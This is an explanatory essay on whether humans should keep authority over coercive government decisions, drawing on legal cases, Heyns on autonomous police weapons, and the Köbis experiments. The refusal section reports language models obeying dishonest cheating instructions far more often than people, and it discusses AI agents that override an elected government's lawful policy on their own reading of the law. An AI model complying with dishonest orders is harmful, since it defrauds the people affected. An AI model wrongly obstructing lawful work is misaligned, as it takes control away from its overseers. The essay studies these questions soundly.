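A public no-fault compensation fund could pay anyone who shows that a decision was wrong and caused a loss. People would not have to sue, which would have spared Grant Bauserman seven years in court. Such a fund suits cases like the muddy number plate, where nobody deserves blame and a quick refund settles the matter. It is less suitable as the only remedy for something like Horizon, because it can pay thousands of people without anyone having to explain why they were accused.

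## Arguments for keeping human authority over coercive decisions

Compensation and named officers help only after a decision has gone wrong. Some writers think people should keep the authority to make certain coercive decisions in the first place, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. On that view, reviewers' error rates matter less, because the person is there for a reason other than catching errors.

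The five most common arguments concern mercy, the standing of the person who judges, the legal powers of officials, human dignity and the ability to disobey.

### Discretion and the drive to the hospital

A legislature writes a rule before it knows the cases, so some people will break the rule in circumstances where punishing them serves no purpose. A police officer can let them go, but a program applies whatever its designers decided beforehand. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, conclude that an agency which automates one part of enforcement should deliberately keep people, and some inefficiency, in another part. For example, a person should review what cameras flag, or hear appeals if punishment is automatic.

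American law often excuses people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm, a defence called necessity. Suppose a father drives at 90 km/h in a 60 km/h zone because his daughter can't breathe, and a camera photographs the car. An officer who reviews the photograph at a desk sees only a number plate and a speed, and will approve the fine. A patrol officer would see the child, but stopping the car might delay her by several minutes. It is therefore best to show mercy later, when the father writes in with the hospital record. The official who reads his letter needs the power to cancel the fine even if the camera measured the speed correctly, because an appeal that considers only whether the car was speeding can't help him.

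A programmer could add an exception that cancels the fine if a hospital admits a passenger within 30 minutes. That would cover this father, but the camera office would need access to hospital records. The system would still fine a driver who sped up to avoid a falling tree. Programmers can keep adding exceptions, but only for cases they have thought of.

Hartzog and colleagues also argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and therefore patchy. In their earlier experiment with a recorded commute, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour. Human review is one possible remedy, but legislatures could also lower the fines. If someone speeds 100 times a year and police catch them five times, they pay $1,000 in $200 fines. Cameras that caught them every time would raise the total to $20,000, but cutting the fine to $10 would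 bring it back to $1,000.

They add that societies need some law-breaking in order to change, citing Gandhi and Martin Luther King. This supports leaving gaps in enforcement but gives little support for trusting officers' discretion, since human officers arrested both men repeatedly.

The main objection to this argument is that discretion also allows bias, which Hartzog and colleagues concede. They cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who writes that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, and that repeated stops alienate whole communities. Joh thinks widespread automated enforcement could change policing drastically for that reason. The Chicago camera study supports her, since Black drivers' share of traffic was much closer to their share of camera tickets than to their share of police stops.

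Officials can also be biased in how they show mercy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 drivers commit the same offence with equally good excuses, and officials waive the fine for 300 people in one group and 100 in the other. Abolishing waivers would make the groups equal, but 400 people would lose a waiver and nobody would be better off. It would make more sense to keep the waivers and monitor how officials use them. This is easier for appeals than for roadside stops, because an appeal leaves a file, while an officer who lets a driver off with a verbal warning may leave no record.

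### Answerability: judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment themselves. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who could one day be a defendant has reason to think "that could have been me", and a community whose members judge each other in this way is governing itself. On their view, a machine cannot take part in this kind of judgment because it is never a defendant.

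In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this argument gives a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better in every measurable respect. They also connect it with mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle. An agency could program a system to waive every first offence, but on their view a waiver by rule isn't mercy. A driver whose fine is waived may not mind the difference, but it matters more to someone facing prison, who may want the person passing sentence to have considered what prison would be like.

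Deportation is a hard case for role-reversibility. An American citizen who works as an immigration judge can order people out of the country but can't be deported. The division chief who terminated 735 student records was presumably in no danger of losing a student visa. Taken literally, the argument counts against these human decisions as well as automated ones. Its supporters could answer that officials can at least imagine losing a home or a career, since those things happen to citizens. But this only helps if officials do imagine it, and someone who approves hundreds of cases in bulk has no time to. Even officials who face the same penalty, such as parking officers who can be fined themselves, may approve other people's fines without thinking about them.

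Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, a speed camera may be better than a police officer at making the powerful feel the effects of their own rules, because it fines the minister who approved it like any other driver. The reply is weaker for systems that detect welfare fraud, because few of the people who approve them will ever be subject to them.

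Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) poses a broader challenge. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the reasons someone might give for such a right and found that none justifies it in general. Accuracy doesn't, because machine-learning tools often make fewer mistakes overall than humans on tasks both can perform. The wish to take part in one's own case doesn't either, because even in criminal trials, Huq points out, defendants usually act through a lawyer, so the law mostly protects the choice of a representative. He reached the same conclusion about people's interest in giving and receiving reasons, and about wider effects on society.

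Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a standard that covers fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment as well as statistical accuracy. A case he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil shows the advantage of this approach. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed an automated background check for housing assistance because it confused her with somebody else, and the mistake came to light only because one employee looked into it. A right to a human decision would not have guaranteed her an employee who did so, whereas fixing the check would help everyone it misidentifies. But Taylor needed her own case corrected straight away, and an improvement to the system might have come too late.

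Individual appeals can add mistakes, according to Huq's essay in the magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. He imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program grades 1,000 students and gets 20 wrong. Five of those students appeal, along with 100 whose grades were correct. If the reviewers fix all five but also wrongly raise 15 others, the number of wrong grades rises from 20 to 30. But if the decisions were fraud penalties, clearing five innocent people may be worth letting 15 guilty people go unpunished.

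The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* draws from Huq's article the lesson that people should insist on better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. This assumes that humans and machines answer the same question. Solove and Matsumi (2024) doubt that, because automated decisions tend to rely on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. A caseworker might ask whether a family should lose its benefit, while a program estimates how closely the family resembles others that lost theirs. Even a very accurate estimate could leave the caseworker's question unanswered.

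Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment. He also thinks machines are feasible only where there are many similar decisions and enough past data, which excludes much of what courts decide at trial. So he and the defenders of role-reversibility would both leave a jury's verdict to people. They are more likely to disagree about bail and sentencing, where Huq thinks a machine could make the predictive judgments.

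### Legal authority: the Pintarich letter

Statutes usually give coercive powers to an office-holder, such as a tax commissioner, who may delegate them to staff. One argument is that an officer must consider the case and reach a conclusion to exercise such a power. A program doesn't consider the case, so its output is not an exercise of the power unless a statute makes it one. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of what machines lack. It could protect someone who receives a demand for money that no official considered.

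In the leading Australian case, the requirement that a person make the decision protected the tax office. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in November 2014, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Pintarich discussed payment by phone with an officer named Celantano, but they came away with different understandings of whether the sum they had discussed would settle the whole debt. Celantano then typed details into a template, which generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, described as "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on the last day. In May 2016 the office decided to waive only a small part of the interest and held him liable for the rest.

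Celantano's evidence appears in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). He had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He said there were hundreds of template letters around. He had made no decision about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he needed a senior officer's approval to waive more than A$75,000. He could have waived all of it himself.

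All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against him. As Huggins (2018) explains in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, they held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but nobody had reached that conclusion. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

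The third judge, Duncan Kerr, would have ruled for Pintarich. He accepted that decisions generally involve both elements but cited an earlier case in which a person had made a decision without any explicit mental engagement. He pointed out that a decision can differ from what its maker intended, which is why courts have a rule for correcting slips in their orders. He also found it artificial for the tax office to rely on the payment arrangement in the letter while disowning the part about interest.

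Kerr's view seems fairer here. Contract law generally holds people to what their words reasonably convey, because the other side can't know what they privately meant. Pintarich could not have known that Celantano hadn't checked the letter. Under the majority's rule, an agency is less bound by its letters if it reads them carelessly.

The rule can also make a computer-generated letter harder to challenge. Australian law lets people ask a court to review a decision, but if an agency can show that nobody made one, the court may find that there is nothing to set aside, even though the person has received a demand and may have paid it. Pintarich had the opposite problem, because he wanted to hold the office to its letter. Both problems arise because a letter's legal status depends on what an official was thinking. A fairer rule would let people rely on an official letter that looks like a decision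 in their favour, but would require an agency that wanted to take something from them to show that an authorised person had considered the case. Courts would still need an exception for obvious errors, such as a letter that states a debt of A$1 million as A$1.

The majority thought such cases would be rare. Kerr disagreed, since several departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions in Australian federal law that authorised computers to make decisions. Such provisions also answer the argument from legal authority, because the missing mental process no longer matters if a statute treats the computer's output as the official's decision. The argument therefore doesn't establish which powers a parliament should automate, but it does require the government to ask parliament openly for the power to automate.

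Since 2017, German administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion or room for evaluation. An automatic reminder fee could meet these conditions, but the disability support assessments that worried Australian critics probably could not.

### Dignity and the Dallas police robot

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations from 2010 to 2016. In a 2016 article in *Human Rights Quarterly*, he considered whether police should have autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone switches them on.

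Heyns contrasted policing with war, where soldiers may generally kill people because they are enemy fighters. Human rights law allows police to kill someone intentionally only if it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so somebody has to judge whether killing this person, at this moment, is the only option. Heyns objected to leaving that judgment to machines, and not only because they might get it wrong. When a machine kills a person because sensor readings match a description written months earlier, nobody has considered whether that person had to die, and the person had nobody to plead with. He thought this reduces a human being to an object.

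People often cite the Dallas police robot in this debate, although it was not autonomous. In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. Officers had talked with Johnson and then decided to kill him, so his death was not the kind Heyns's dignity argument describes.

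The harder question in Dallas was whether the killing was unavoidable. A robot's operator is in no danger and can wait, which can make lethal force less necessary, but that safety can also make killing easier. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remotely operated robots to kill in extreme situations, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. As in Dallas, the dispute was about killing from a distance, and a person would still have made the decision.

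The real test of the dignity argument is a machine that makes the decision itself, such as a robot that fires when it detects someone raising a gun. Suppose that in 1,000 armed confrontations human officers would wrongly kill ten people and the robot would wrongly kill four. Keeping the decision human would then lead to six more wrongful deaths. Officers who shoot a man because they mistake his phone for a gun don't obviously treat him with more respect than the robot would, and it is doubtful that he would choose the higher risk so that a person made the decision. Woods, in *Robophobia*, describes a large body of research suggesting that people routinely prefer humans to robots that perform better, including in courts and armies, and he would see the same prejudice here.

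Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the numbers are invented, and that nobody has shown a machine can tell a man surrendering a gun from a man aiming one. This is right for now, but it would no longer hold if the machines became accurate enough. They can also answer that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever the total. Many people accept this about torture, so it can't be dismissed as prejudice against robots. Still, six deaths are a lot to accept for a principle whose benefit is hard to describe to the people who would die.

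The argument is easier to accept for deliberate killing than for other coercion. A speeding fine does not treat the driver as an object, and neither does an automatic gate that closes on a car without a ticket. Detention falls between these cases and killing. If a computer sends an innocent man to a cell overnight, he can be released and compensated, but he still has some of the same complaint, because nobody considered whether he should be there.

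### Refusal and the Köbis experiments

A government that wants to do something unlawful on a large scale usually needs many people's help. Some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Software does what its operators have set it up to do, so replacing officials with software may remove a check that no statute mentions.

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues compared how often people and language models follow dishonest instructions. In one task, participants earned more money if they reported higher rolls of a die. Some of them wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model, to report the rolls for them. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the human agents complied about 42% of the time and the models about 93%. In a second task, reporting income for tax, people complied with fully dishonest instructions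 about 26% of the time and models about 61%. Forbidding the models to misreport reduced their compliance more than a general reminder about ethics did, but such warnings usually didn't eliminate cheating.

The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. The human agents also had little to lose by refusing. An official who refuses an order may lose a job, a pension or a promotion, so the rate of compliance in a real agency could be well above 42%. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest setting on a machine they believed was giving another person electric shocks.

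Real officials often comply too, as Robodebt's staff did when they applied income averages by hand. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the department's leadership in 2017 that the debts were wrong, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

Whether refusal works as a check depends on how the agency organises the work. If an unlawful operation needs ten particular officials, and each has an independent 42% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about one in 6,000. But if managers can pass the task to someone else whenever an official refuses, they need to ask only about 24 people on average to find ten who will do it. Copies of one language model are not independent, so if one copy accepts an instruction, nearly all of them probably will, and if one refuses, the operation may stop.

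In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse instructions that would break them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever gives the orders, and they think the requirement is especially important for agents that governments use. A law-following agent could be better than many officials at refusing unlawful orders, since it has no income or promotion to lose.

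An agent that refuses unlawful instructions must decide what the law requires, which is difficult. Robodebt's managers did not tell staff to break the law. An agent that relied on the department's own account of its powers would have raised the debts, whereas one that read the statute might have noticed that debts had to be calculated from fortnightly income. But an agent that acts on its own reading of the law will sometimes be wrong and obstruct an elected government's lawful policy. As a reasonable compromise, the agent could stop and refer the instruction to an official outside the chain of command, such as an ombudsman. Someone would also have to prevent the agency from switching off the agent's refusals, which is easier to do secretly than overriding the refusals of several hundred employees.

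Officials and law-following agents can refuse an order only if someone gives it. In another of the *Nature* experiments, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only about 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie. A minister who sets a target for recovered debt and doesn't ask how it is met is in a similar position.

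### Consistency and the case for automation

The general case for automation is that people in the same job decide similar cases differently, while a program gives the same answer to the same facts. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this human variation noise, and their 2021 book *Noise* describes a study in which 208 American federal judges each considered the same 16 imaginary criminal cases. The judges were unanimous about imprisonment in only three of them, and for a typical case the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three years. A defendant's liberty therefore depended partly on which judge was available.

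The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues that where automation outperforms human decisions, the law should sometimes give people a right to demand it and sometimes oblige organisations to use it. In coercive decisions, for example, a defendant might prefer a tested scoring system to a judge known for harsh sentences. Keeping people in charge also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Huq recounts how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer.

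However, the value of consistency depends on the rule, and Robodebt consistently applied a bad one. If 100 officials had each worked out debts in their own way, some would have phoned the employer. A consistent mistake is easier to find and to correct for everyone at once, though, provided that somebody is looking for it. Different programs can also apply the same law differently, as the experiment with 52 programmers showed.

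Just Security warns that removing discretion can turn the rule of law, in which legal limits bind the government as well as the public, into rule by law, in which the government uses law mainly to control people. It reports that many people favour automating high-volume, low-impact decisions because human ones are inconsistent and slow. But more uniform punishment is an improvement only if the government also obeys its own rules.

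The case for consistency is therefore strongest where the legal question is narrow, the records are reliable and the consequence is small and reversible. The table shows where each argument for human authority applies instead.

| Argument | Decisions it covers best | Decisions it covers poorly | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Penalties for acts that people may have good reason to commit | Payments that depend on one fixed fact | Power to cancel a penalty that is legally correct |
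| Answerability | Criminal guilt, sentencing and detention | Parking fines and routine tax | Time to consider the individual |
| Legal authority | Powers that a statute gives to an official | Powers that a statute lets a computer exercise | A duty to reach and record a conclusion |
| Dignity | Deliberate killing and other serious force | Fines and debts | Control at the moment of force |
| Refusal | Large operations against many people | Single minor penalties | Protection from dismissal, and no easy way around a refusal |

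A decision that can be automated when its consequences are small may need a person when they are serious. A single seatbelt fine is a minor penalty, but several can lead to a driver losing their licence. An agency could automate the fines and still require a person to decide before they take away a licence that someone needs to earn a living.
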